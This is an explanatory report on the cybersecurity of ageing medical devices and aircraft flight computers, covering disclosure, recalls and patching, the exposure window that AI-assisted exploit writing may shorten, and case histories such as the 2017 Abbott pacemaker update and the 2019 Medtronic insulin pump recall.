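# How exposed old medical devices and aircraft electronics are to AI-assisted hacking

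## Why medical and aircraft computers stay in service for decades

Infusion pumps, pacemakers, patient monitors and airliner flight computers contain embedded systems, which are computers built into a device to run it. Many are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill someone. Hospitals and airlines keep them far longer than an office keeps a laptop, and researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in them during that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Writing an exploit, a working way to use such a flaw, used to take a specialist when the device was unfamiliar. AI models can now do part of that work, but the devices change no faster than before.

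Many security flaws have been reported publicly so far, but no known victims. In *Cybersecurity*, its running list of warnings since 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration says it knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in any of the listed cases, and of no device in clinical use that anyone has purposely targeted. This is only limited reassurance. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats* (2025), Christian Dameff, an emergency physician who studies cyberattacks on hospitals, testified that hospitals would probably not notice a skilled intruder hiding in a medical device.

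### One pump and one flight computer

An infusion pump delivers controlled amounts of fluids such as nutrients, painkillers or chemotherapy drugs into a patient's body. A trained user sets the rate and duration, and the pump's firmware, the software stored on the device to run its hardware, applies those settings. Pumps were once not connected to other systems. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, describes how hospitals now connect them wirelessly to medication systems and patient records. The connection improves care but also gives attackers a possible way to reach the pump.

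An infusion pump can cause harm without being hacked. According to FDA's *Infusion Pumps*, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with the pumps from 2005 through 2009, including many injuries and deaths. Software defects were among the most common problems.

The elevator aileron computer, a flight computer in the Airbus A320 family, helps move the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command. The autopilot stayed engaged, the aircraft lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* gave the trigger as intense solar radiation, which could corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributed this susceptibility to a software update. This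 was a safety defect, not a cyberattack, but the repair shows what it takes to change software on aircraft in service.

### Long-lived hardware, short-lived software

Infusion pumps are at the short end of the range, with an average life of eight to ten years according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Representative Gary Palmer, who chaired the 2025 hearing, said that medical device hardware in general can last 10 to 30 years, but that the software becomes obsolete much sooner. Michelle Jump, chief executive of the consultancy MedSec, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that hospitals use devices for 10, 15 or 20 years, while suppliers may support the software components inside for only a fraction of that time.

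Those components are often ordinary commercial products. Jump (2025) explained in written testimony, *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats*, that manufacturers build on Windows, Bluetooth and off-the-shelf chips because doing so is cheaper. They often rely on these products well beyond the life the suppliers intended. Support for a device typically ends when a key part such as the operating system loses support. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 and ended general support in October 2025, though special editions for equipment makers are supported for some years longer. A hospital that bought a device with the ordinary edition in 2020 and keeps it for fifteen years will have had general support for about a third of that time.

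Replacing equipment on schedule would close the gap, but few hospitals can pay for it. Wang and Rui, who work for the maintenance business Sodexo HTM, compared its records with the useful lives that the American Hospital Association publishes, and found that hospitals kept equipment 2.3 times as long on average. The comparison is limited because hospitals use the association's figures mostly for depreciation, and because a maintenance company has an interest in showing that old equipment can go on working. Still, Wang and Rui's rough cost estimate helps explain why hospitals keep equipment so long. Community hospitals spend about $24 billion a year on medical equipment, and would need to spend about $55 billion to keep to the association's schedule. Dameff described one hospital system that bought parts for an old CT scanner on eBay because it could not afford a new scanner.

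Aircraft designs last even longer. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) covers versions of the A320 family from the first generation, which entered service in 1988, to the re-engined one that followed in 2016. For the flight computer, whether the unit can accept new software matters more than when support for a commercial operating system ends. EASA lists the same computer in two forms, and mechanics can load data into only one of them.

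*Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* (2023), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), defines a legacy device as one that cannot be reasonably protected against current cyber threats, so age alone does not make a device legacy. Health-ISAC's *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices*, from the health sector's information-sharing body, adds that a device can therefore become legacy whenever attackers develop a technique it cannot withstand. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), a study for the FDA, points out that a device can also be legacy on the day it is bought. Kevin Fu, a former head of device security at the FDA, uses the term more narrowly, for devices that are "insecurable" because their software was not designed to accept a patch.

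Nobody knows how many legacy medical devices are in use. Erik Decker, head of information security at the hospital group Intermountain Health, estimated from bed numbers that US hospitals hold some 10 million connected devices of all kinds, but could not say what share is legacy. The main reason, which Jessica Wilkerson of the FDA gave in *Legacy devices report highlights need for data to support future policies* (Al-Faruque, 2023), is that the data are spread across separate hospitals, clinics and patients' homes. Resale makes old devices harder to count and tends to move them to the hospitals least able to look after them.

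### From a private report to a fix

A flaw usually becomes public through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports it privately to the maker so that a fix or warning is ready before publication. An authorised organisation assigns it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue. The maker or another assessor scores its severity from 0 to 10. A public advisory, often from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, then describes the flaw and its remedies. For a medical device, the FDA may add its own warning, and the maker may issue a recall, which means correcting or removing a marketed device. A recall may involve only a software update, and the device need not leave the hospital.

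One case from December 2021 shows most of these steps. CISA published an advisory on a networked infusion system with flaws that a remote attacker could use to read sensitive information or change settings. The FDA issued an alert the next day. The maker had written new software but found that about 1,200 pumps needed new hardware. Hospitals had to rely on temporary protection until those parts arrived.

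After an advisory is published, hospital staff first have to find out which of their devices contain the flaw. MITRE notes that if the flaw is in a component many manufacturers use, staff may have to write to manufacturers and assess hundreds or thousands of devices. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software components in a product, shortens the search. If no patch exists yet, the hospital needs a compensating control, which protects the device from the outside, for example by isolating it on the network.

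Aviation regulators can force changes through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or restrict an aircraft type. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the order allows. EASA issued its emergency directive on the elevator aileron computer on 28 November 2025, 29 days after the JetBlue event, and required airlines to replace or modify the affected units before the next flight. The only exception was a short flight without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its own version of the order and counted 2,007 US aircraft under it in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). About 550 of them might need the change, at an estimated three hours' work each. The FAA skipped the usual public comment because of the danger.

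US hospitals face no comparable order when a device's support ends. Jump writes that no regulation prohibits them from continuing to use it, and that responsibility for the security risk passes from the maker to the hospital, even if the hospital lacks the staff to manage it.

### What a severity score leaves out

The severity score that advisories normally quote measures how an attacker can reach a flaw, how hard the flaw is to exploit, and how exploiting it affects the secrecy, correctness and availability of data and functions. Security teams can use the score to sort a long list of flaws, but it is a poor guide to the risk of injury, because the same flaw in the same networking component can have the same score in a printer and in a drug pump. The score does not account for which drug the pump is delivering, whether a nurse would notice a wrong dose, or whether a second flight computer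 would take over from the first.

Unit 42 points to pump flaws that expose sensitive information only to someone with physical access to the pump, which makes an attack less likely but still possible. The score partly accounts for this, but not for who can enter a particular ward.

Safety regulators start with the harm a fault could cause. The FDA puts a recall in Class I when there is a reasonable probability that using the device will cause serious harm or death, and in Class II when the harm would be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. Of the 87 pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, 14 were Class I and 70 were Class II. EASA reasoned the same way about the flight computer. It treated a brief loss of height as an emergency because, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevators could take the aircraft beyond its structural limits.

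### What a safety-critical patch needs

Patching a safety-critical device is harder than downloading an update to an office computer and restarting it, because engineers have to change the software without disturbing the function that keeps someone alive. Even standard protections can interfere with that function. Ordinary anti-malware software, for example, may impair a pump's operation, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

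Then the maker has to test the whole device again. Decker told Congress that patches for medical devices must pass rigorous quality checks before anyone can apply them, and that this builds a delay into the process. The A320 case is a good argument for that delay, since the fault arrived in an update. The remedy was mostly a software fix. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* described it as essentially a reversal of the recent update, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights. A botched security patch is harder to undo safely, because the earlier version has the flaw that the patch was meant to fix.

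Some changes also need a regulator's approval. The FDA does not normally require a new application when a maker changes a device only to strengthen its security. But if a change does require one, the whole device must meet the current cybersecurity standard, even when the change has nothing to do with security. That standard rose in March 2023, when US law began requiring cybersecurity information in applications to market connected medical devices (section 524B). Having to bring the whole device up to standard pushes makers to improve old designs, but it may also discourage them from changing those designs at all.

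Finally, someone has to install the patch on every unit. The manufacturer may do this on site or remotely, or the hospital or a service company may do it. Battelle's *The Long Shadow of Old Tech*, a contractor's article, notes that manual updates take devices out of service, which tempts hospitals to postpone them. Aircraft have the same problem. ch-aviation understood that older A320s needed a hardware fix, while newer ones needed only a software fix.

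### Four questions and an exposure window

An AI cyber agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to find or exploit security flaws with little human direction. It can run a test, read the result and choose the next test, a choice that earlier tools left to a person.

What such an agent changes for a given device depends on four questions:

1. Is there a flaw?
2. Can an attacker reach it?
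3. How much skill and time does using it take?
4. Can someone fix or shield the device first?

AI agents affect the first and third most directly. They do not give an attacker physical access to a pump that has no network connection. They may help a manufacturer write a fix sooner, but someone still has to test it and install it on each unit.

The fourth question is a race, and simple arithmetic shows how the race can turn. The exposure window is the time during which a flaw can be exploited and a device in use has neither a fix nor adequate protection. Take an invented example: a hospital group owns 1,000 devices with the same flaw and patches them at an even rate over T days, and a working exploit appears on day t. On that day 1,000 × (1 − t/T) devices are still unpatched, and the number falls in a straight line to zero on day T. Adding up the exposed devices day by day gives the area of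 a triangle with that height and a base of T − t days:

exposed device-days = 1,000 × (T − t)² / (2T)

| Days to patch every device (T) | Day the exploit appears (t) | Exposed device-days |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 90,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 245,025 |
| 250 | 5 | 120,050 |

If the exploit arrives on day 5 instead of day 200, exposure grows 2.7 times even if the hospitals patch at the same pace. Patching twice as fast would not fully offset the increase. To return to 90,000 device-days, the hospitals would have to finish patching in about 190 days. Device-days measure the opportunity for attack, not the number of attacks, and the calculation assumes that an attacker can reach every device, which is often untrue.

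It also assumes that every device can take the patch. A device that cannot be patched stays exposed until its owner shields or retires it. If 25 such devices stay in use, unshielded, for ten years after the exploit appears, they add 91,250 device-days, slightly more than the whole group of 1,000 in the first row of the table. If the hospital isolates them effectively within 30 days, they add 750.

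## 2008 to 2019: implants and pumps, from laboratory demonstrations to recalls

A hospital can isolate or retire a drug pump that it cannot patch, but it has fewer choices with a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator because removing one requires surgery. In 2008 a group of researchers tested how well one such implant's radio link resisted misuse. The group included the cardiologist William Maisel and the computer scientists Daniel Halperin (then a doctoral student), Tadayoshi Kohno, and Kevin Fu (who later worked at the FDA).

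### A defibrillator on a laboratory bench

An implantable defibrillator usually sits under the skin below the collarbone, with thin wires leading to the heart. It can speed up a slow heartbeat with small electrical signals and stop a dangerously fast one with a large shock. Doctors change its settings by radio, using a clinic computer called a programmer. *Heart-Device Hacking Risks Seen* (Winstein, 2008) reported that manufacturers sold programmers only to physicians to prevent tampering.

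Halperin's team tested one Medtronic model, on sale in the US since 2003. On a laboratory bench, they used an inexpensive software-controlled radio to read an invented patient's name, diagnosis and date of birth, according to the University of Washington. They then switched off the therapy settings, so the device could not respond to a dangerous heart rhythm. They also made it deliver a shock that could induce ventricular fibrillation, a potentially lethal rhythm.

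An attacker would have had to be near the patient, because implants of this kind typically received signals over several feet, though the university warned that newer technology was extending the range. The work also took a high level of expertise, and the team left details out of the paper so that nobody could use it to harm patients. Maisel told Winstein that the finding was "a theoretical risk, not an actual risk" and that nobody should consider having a defibrillator removed.

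The researchers had told the FDA a month before the news broke. The agency replied that it was already working on security standards for medical devices that receive instructions by radio, and that the chance of a hacker reprogramming a defibrillator was "extremely remote". Medtronic accepted the findings but called the risk to patients low. Boston Scientific, a competitor, told Winstein that it used encryption and doubted that anyone could hack its devices.

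Medtronic also raised a design problem with no clean solution. If every defibrillator had its own password, a doctor treating an unconscious stranger might be unable to control the device. Scientific American's *Heart-Stopper* (2008) pointed out that security measures must also not drain the battery or interfere with the device's lifesaving functions. The researchers had therefore built three prototype defences that drew no power from the implant's battery. One sounded an alarm when someone tried a security-sensitive operation, another checked whether a request came from an authorised device, and the third produced a vibration the patient could feel. They tested one of the three in a material similar to human tissue.

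The study showed that one widely used type of implant had a serious flaw, and what an attacker could do with it. It contained no evidence on how often anyone would try. The same evidence was missing in every case over the next eleven years, which made later decisions about fixes hard.

### Insulin pumps in 2011

An insulin pump sits outside the body and delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. In 2011 a man with type 1 diabetes showed that his own pump could be hacked. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, a study of how the FDA monitors devices already on the market, cited the case a year later. It also noted that implants still mostly sent information to doctors rather than receiving it, but that manufacturers could easily modify the technology to let doctors reprogram devices remotely. Remote treatment would be convenient for patients, but it would also give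 attackers more functions to misuse.

The security company McAfee demonstrated an attack on a Medtronic insulin pump too. The American College of Cardiology's *Hack Attacks* (2012) went from that demonstration to speculating that someone could disrupt the heart implants of many people in a crowd. The pump demonstration gave little support for this, since heart implants are different devices with different radio links. Medtronic responded in a friendlier way than manufacturers often did to such news in later years. It thanked the security community for the information and said it was working harder to prevent tampering with its insulin pumps.

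Medtronic (2013) still described the risk to heart implants as low because an attacker would have to be close by. It promised to assess new protections when someone found new flaws, provided the protections did not compromise the therapy. These statements did not commit the company to changing insulin pumps that people were already wearing.

### The FDA advises hospitals to stop using a pump

In July 2015 the FDA published *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015), a warning about a computerised pump that hospitals used for general infusions. The American Hospital Association (2015) reported that Hospira, which made the pump, and an independent researcher had confirmed that someone could reach it through a hospital's network, take control of it and change the dose. The FDA knew of no patient harm and no unauthorised access in a hospital, but it strongly encouraged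 hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible.

This case was more worrying than the defibrillator because the pumps could be reached over a hospital network. An attacker inside that network does not have to be in the building and may be able to reach every pump of that model on it, while an attacker near a patient can reach only one implant, or a few.

*Cybersecurity of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Slotwiner, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the July warning as the FDA's first cybersecurity advisory to the medical community, but iHealthBeat's *FDA Urges Hospitals To Stop Using Hackable Medication Pump* mentions an earlier notice, in May 2015, about two other Hospira models. Unlike that notice, the July warning advised hospitals to stop using the product.

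That advice was much easier to give than it would have been for a current model with no obvious substitute, because Hospira was already retiring the pump. The company had announced in May 2013 that it would retire the model for business reasons, according to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses*. It did so on 31 May 2015, and SecurityWeek reported that the company expected to have the pump off the market by the end of the year. The FDA was therefore asking hospitals to replace sooner a pump they would have had to replace anyway.

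For the months in between, Hospira offered a software update that closed some of the ways into the pump. Slotwiner and colleagues write that the update eliminated the vulnerability, but Hospira, in a notice quoted by *FDA warns of security flaw in Hospira infusion pumps*, promised only "another layer of security" for pumps that would stay in use for a few more months. The company's more modest description is safer to rely on.

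Hospira declined to say how many of the pumps were still in use, so nobody outside the company could tell how well the advice had worked. The FDA noted that third parties were still selling the pumps, and a hospital that bought one second-hand might never have been on Hospira's mailing list.

### What the FDA asked of manufacturers

By the time of the Hospira warning, the FDA had begun to publish guidance on device security. In October 2014 it issued premarket guidance recommending that companies consider security when designing a new device, and that their applications describe the risks they had found and the protections they had chosen. In December 2016 it added postmarket guidance for devices already on sale, asking manufacturers to monitor for new vulnerabilities, assess them and fix them for as long as the product was in use.

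Both documents were voluntary, but Slotwiner and colleagues explain that following FDA guidance often made the agency's review easier and faster. Companies therefore had more reason to comply when they wanted approval for a new device than they did afterwards. The FDA did not test a device's security itself before the device went on sale. Congress did not require security information in applications for new connected devices until 2023.

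Some older duties were binding, however, and the 2016 guidance explained how they applied to security flaws. How they applied depended on whether the risk of patient harm was "controlled" or "uncontrolled". A manufacturer had to consider both how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt as a result. The risk was controlled if all existing protections together left it acceptably low, and uncontrolled if they did not.

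An easily exploited flaw could therefore count as controlled if the worst outcome was trivial, and a flaw that was hard to exploit could count as uncontrolled if it could cause death. A compensating control could also change a flaw from uncontrolled to controlled without any change to the device. The FDA counted only physical injury or death as patient harm here, so a flaw that exposed medical records was a privacy problem, which other laws covered.

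The classification decided what the manufacturer had to tell the FDA:

| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk of patient harm | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Typical response | Routine update | Prompt fix, with interim protection until it is ready |
| Report to the FDA | Generally no advance report | Required, unless the maker meets the conditions for an exemption |

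The exemption gave manufacturers an incentive to act quickly. The FDA did not intend to enforce the reporting requirement if nobody had suffered serious harm and the manufacturer told customers about the flaw and any interim protection within 30 days, then delivered a fix within 60 days. The manufacturer also had to belong to an organisation that shares information about threats, such as Health-ISAC.

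Most security patches were classed as controlled, so they normally need no new application. The FDA treated them as device enhancements. A routine patch doesn't change the treatment, and waiting for a reviewer would leave the device exposed for longer. The Digital Medicine Society's summary of FDA advice on off-the-shelf software lists the exceptions as patches that change the device's intended use or compromise its safety or effectiveness.

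Manufacturers mostly had a poor excuse when they blamed the regulator for slow routine updates. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, from 2019, noted that the FDA had repeatedly said security updates were routine and seldom needed additional review, yet most device makers were still slow to deliver them.

### A short seller publishes first

On 25 August 2016, four months before the postmarket guidance came out, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. The report relied on research by MedSec, the security company that Michelle Jump now heads. Muddy Waters claimed that weaknesses in a bedside transmitter, which relays data from an implant to the patient's clinic, left about 500,000 implants open to unauthorised reprogramming.

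Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude shares short, so it would profit if the price fell. St. Jude was then in the final stages of negotiating its sale to Abbott. Muddy Waters had released the report directly to the public, without coordinated disclosure, so no fix was available when patients read about it in the news.

St. Jude denied the claims in a rebuttal published by NS Medical Devices, citing its access controls, encryption and the limited range of the radio link. It also argued that the transmitter contained no commands for programming an implant, so only a physician could direct a change in therapy. The company then sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation.

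Outsiders had trouble deciding whom to believe. Researchers at the University of Michigan soon found errors in the Muddy Waters report, but they did not rule out the vulnerabilities. That autumn a separate group of specialists examined the devices and confirmed some of the flaws. Matthew Green, a member of the group, later described the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* and said the lawsuit was part of the reason he had not written about it sooner. The dispute was delaying information that doctors needed.

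On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that the devices were vulnerable. Abbott, which had just completed its purchase of St. Jude, released a patch for the transmitter the same day. The patch stopped anyone from taking over the transmitter to send unauthorised commands to an implant, according to Saxon's *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*. St. Jude's assurance about the transmitter had been wrong, even if parts of the Muddy Waters report were wrong as well.

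The HIPAA Journal reported that Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, took the announcement as proof that St. Jude would never have fixed the flaws if his firm had not gone public. There is some support for his view, since the first patch came 137 days after the report and the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter in April 2017. Alder writes that the letter raised possible serious problems in the company's manufacturing and quality management, and gave Abbott 15 days to respond with a plan for correcting the security and safety issues. But Block had a financial interest in this version of events, and nobody can know what St. Jude would have done with a private report. Publishing first also left patients and doctors with an alarming claim, a flat denial and nothing they could install for more than four months. Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reported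 in 2018 that Abbott had settled with Muddy Waters, so no court ruled on the claims.

### Three updates in twenty months

The transmitter patch was easy to deploy because it installed itself over the patient's home connection. Within two months it had reached about 300,000 transmitters, covering more than 80% of actively monitored patients. These figures come from Saxon, who chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, so she was well placed to know them but not neutral. She reports no adverse events from the patch.

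The pacemakers themselves also needed new firmware. The FDA approved the update on 23 August 2017 and announced it six days later. Security patches generally need no FDA approval, but this one did, and the FDA treated it as a recall. Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) quoted Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, as saying that no earlier FDA notice of this kind had affected an implanted device.

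CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) lists three flaws. Exploiting any of them required a highly skilled attacker within radio range. The pacemakers did not reliably check whether a command came from an authorised source, so an attacker could change settings or interfere with pacing. They also did not properly restrict power use, so an attacker could shorten the battery's life. Some older models sent patient information without encryption. Researchers had publicly demonstrated exploitation, but no exploit code was available.

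These flaws had severity scores of 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1. The battery flaw scored only 5.3, but a pacemaker battery that runs down early can require another operation, and it can be an emergency for a patient whose heart does not beat adequately without pacing.

Almost every account of the case cites the figure of 465,000 pacemakers, which comes from the FDA and covers only the United States. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* adds 280,000 in other countries. In April 2018 Abbott released its third update, for implanted defibrillators. Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018) puts the number of patients with these devices at about 350,000. The three figures total 1,095,000, which is consistent with Saxon's total of over one million people.

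The American Hospital Association (2018) reported that the defibrillator update dealt with the security flaws and also reduced the danger from batteries that could suddenly run down, a defect that had led to a recall in 2016. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a 2026 review of FDA warnings, traces the defect to clusters of lithium that created abnormal electrical connections inside the battery. After the update, an affected defibrillator would vibrate to alert the patient if its battery was draining too fast. Although the battery defect was unrelated to hacking, the alert gave doctors who were unsure about the security fix another reason to install the update.

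Some of the defibrillators could not take the update. Patients with these devices could have the radio link turned off instead, but they would lose remote monitoring. For many patients that would be a bad trade, because nobody has recorded the kind of attack it protects against, while Saxon cites studies in which patients with remote monitoring had fewer hospital admissions and lower mortality.

The pacemaker update was announced 369 days after the Muddy Waters report, and the defibrillator update 600 days after it. Both delays far exceed the 60 days in the FDA's guidance, even allowing for the guidance not existing when the report came out.

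### Is the cure riskier than the flaw?

Installing the pacemaker update took about three minutes. The patient had to be in the clinic with a health care provider, and during those minutes the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the FDA's notice, which gave failure rates from the manufacturer's experience with earlier firmware updates. Multiplying them by the number of US pacemakers shows what they would mean if every patient had the update:

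| Problem during the update | Quoted rate | Expected cases among 465,000 pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

Most of these problems are minor or easy for a clinic to correct, but a complete loss of function is serious, at least for patients who depend on the pacemaker for every heartbeat. Abbott's advisory board suggested that these patients have the update where doctors could provide temporary pacing and replace the device immediately.

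Fourteen failures is a small number for 465,000 people, but there were no known attacks. Assuming a complete failure during the update and a successful attack would do a patient equal harm, the update would be worth having only if the patient's chance of being attacked over the remaining life of the pacemaker was greater than 3 in 100,000. No one had data to estimate that chance. It could be far lower for an ordinary patient and higher for a head of government.

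Assuming that a failed update and an attack would do equal harm probably understates the case for updating, because an update fails in a clinic, in front of people who can deal with it, while an attack could happen anywhere. An attack might also affect more than one person. However, patients who decline the update can still get the fix later. Someone whose pacemaker is near the end of its battery life could reasonably skip the update and get the new firmware in the replacement device, since pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with it.

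The FDA and Abbott left the decision to patients and their doctors, and recommended that they discuss it at the next regular visit. They advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution. Stephanie Domas, an engineer at Battelle, told Fox Business in *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* that this was really the first time doctors had to decide whether to fix a cyber threat when the fix itself carried a safety risk. Most doctors had far less experience judging hacking risks than side effects. *Beyond Clinical Risk*, by Thompson, Sweet and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment with 2,666 participants and starts from the observation that it remains unclear how patients weigh such abstract threats against concrete medical benefits.

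About a quarter of patients who visited a clinic after the announcement received the update, according to Saxon. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study with the same result and no pacing failures. The share of all pacemakers updated by then was probably lower, since the figure covers only patients who visited a clinic. Abbott had earlier declined to tell Fox Business how many patients had received the update.

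Saxon reports no major adverse effects and no pacemaker that the update permanently disabled. However, the quoted rate was only about one disabled pacemaker per 33,000 updates, so tens of thousands of successful updates would not prove that this rate overstated the risk. *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices*, a 2023 review, mentions reports of pacemakers malfunctioning when doctors tried to read them after a firmware update, and advises particular care with patients who depend on pacing.

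Low uptake of an update can add more exposure than slow development. Before the update existed, 465,000 US pacemakers went without new firmware for 369 days, or about 172 million device-days. If three quarters of them then stayed on the old firmware, they would add another 127 million device-days a year and pass the development period's total in about 16 months. These figures exaggerate the real exposure because the transmitter patch had already removed one way of reaching the implants, some patients would have had the update later, and an attacker would still have needed to stand near each patient. Even so, developing the update faster would have achieved only part of the possible benefit.

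The equipment used to update implants can also have flaws. In October 2018 the FDA warned about two Medtronic programmers, the clinic computers that doctors use to update the company's heart implants.

### The insulin pumps that had to be replaced

On 27 June 2019 Medtronic and the FDA told users of some older insulin pumps to change to a different model. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) names the MiniMed 508 and pumps in the Paradigm series. Someone nearby could connect to one of these pumps by radio and change its settings or stop the insulin. The American Hospital Association (2019) listed the possible results as high blood sugar, low blood sugar or a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

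Medtronic could not fix the flaw adequately with software, so it recalled the pumps and provided patients with alternatives. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the recall affected 11 models and an estimated 4,000 patients in the United States. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Potential Cybersecurity Risks*. Suzanne Schwartz, a deputy director at the FDA, knew of no patient harmed by the flaw, but called the risk of leaving it unaddressed "significant".

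The recall came eight years after the public demonstrations on insulin pumps. Medtronic had released newer models in that time, and many patients had presumably switched to them through routine replacement, which would help explain why only 4,000 were left. The delay made the recall smaller and cheaper, but patients who kept an old pump were exposed for longer.

Some users had kept the pump on purpose, because people with diabetes had written software that used the flaw to adjust insulin automatically, a practice that users call looping. A contributor to the patient website ASweetLife complained that the flaw had been well known for many years, and suspected that the success of looping was the real reason for the recall. She offered no evidence, and Schwartz's explanation is enough to account for the recall. Her practical objection is stronger. Looping relied on the same weakness that let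 a stranger command the pump, so a more secure replacement could leave these users with worse control of their blood sugar.

### Updating compared with replacing

The Abbott and Medtronic cases show how differently a recall can work:

| | Transmitter patch, 2017 | Pacemaker update, 2017 | Insulin pump replacement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US scale | About 300,000 transmitters in two months | 465,000 pacemakers | About 4,000 patients |
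| What the patient had to do | Keep the transmitter connected | Visit a clinic and agree to the update | Change to another pump |
| Uptake | More than 80% of actively monitored patients | About 25% of patients who visited a clinic | Depended on each user making the exchange |
| Main risk to the patient | No adverse events known | Small chance that the pacemaker malfunctions | Adjusting to a different pump, loss of looping |

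The automatic patch was clearly the fastest fix. It was ready first and reached most patients within weeks, because nobody had to choose to install it or make an appointment. The pacemaker update took about eight months longer to become available, and patients then received it only as they came in for routine cardiology visits. Replacing a device can be quick once a substitute is available, but Medtronic and the FDA did not offer replacements for the insulin pumps until long after the first demonstrations.

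Cost is harder to compare because it was split among the companies, clinics and patients. At three minutes each, updating 465,000 pacemakers would take 23,250 hours, not counting any conversation about risks. Most patients could get the update at a visit they would have made anyway, so the extra expense per person was modest. Medtronic had to supply a whole pump for each exchange, but for less than 1% as many people as were in the US pacemaker recall. Replacing the pacemakers would have required 465,000 operations, each with a risk of complications. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* is right that Abbott's updates were cheaper, faster and safer than replacement. Its claim that they also increased adoption is generous, since only a quarter of clinic patients got the update.

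The safest remedy for the patient depends mostly on whether the device is implanted. A person can quickly swap one insulin pump for another, but replacing an implant requires surgery. A software update is much safer than surgery, even if the update has a small chance of failing, so the ability to accept updates matters more in a pacemaker than in a pump. The manufacturer has to build in that ability years before anyone knows which flaw an update will need to fix.

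One advantage of replacing a device rather than patching it is that the old software goes out of use too, unless someone else starts using the old device. Dealers were still selling the Hospira pump after the company had stopped making it, and the ASweetLife contributor worried that the 2019 recall would make used Medtronic pumps harder to find.

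## 2017 to 2024: flaws in shared software and slow patching in hospitals

In the pacemaker and insulin pump recalls, one company had designed the faulty product and could work out which models had the flaw. WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, however, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which runs inside many unrelated products. Attackers use ransomware to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. WannaCry copied itself between Windows computers without anyone having to open a file. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier for the versions it still supported.

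Comodo's *Patch Management Remains A Struggle For Healthcare Industry* (2017) reported more than 230,000 infected computers in over 150 countries. Britain's National Health Service suffered badly, although the attackers had not singled it out.

That total does not separate office computers from those that run scanners or laboratory instruments. In September 2022 John Riggi, the cybersecurity adviser of the American Hospital Association (AHA), cited WannaCry when he argued that outdated technology in medical devices puts hospitals at risk. The connection is plausible because many devices run Windows. *It takes a pirate to know one*, an article on ethical hacking, reports that health care organisations often still used Windows XP after Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for it. Ransomware can infect a scanner's computer even if the attackers did not target it, and doctors can't use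 the scanner until someone restores the computer.

Hospital staff can usually tell that a device runs Windows, but many other shared components aren't visible from the outside. From 2019, the FDA focused much of its attention on these components. None of the eight cybersecurity alerts it lists from before October 2019 was about a component that several manufacturers used, but five of the next seven were.

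### Five components inside many devices

The first of these alerts, on 1 October 2019, was about eleven flaws in IPnet, a component that lets a device exchange data over a network. Researchers named the flaws URGENT/11. Trend Micro's *FDA Warns Against URGENT/11 Vulnerabilities Affecting Medical Devices and Hospital Networks* described IPnet as a decade old. Six flaws were critical because an attacker on the network could use them to take control of a device. The other five could stop a device from working properly. The security vendor Censinet later wrote that 52% of infusion pumps had a critical operating-system flaw first found in 2019. The date and description fit URGENT/11, but Censinet may have meant a different flaw.

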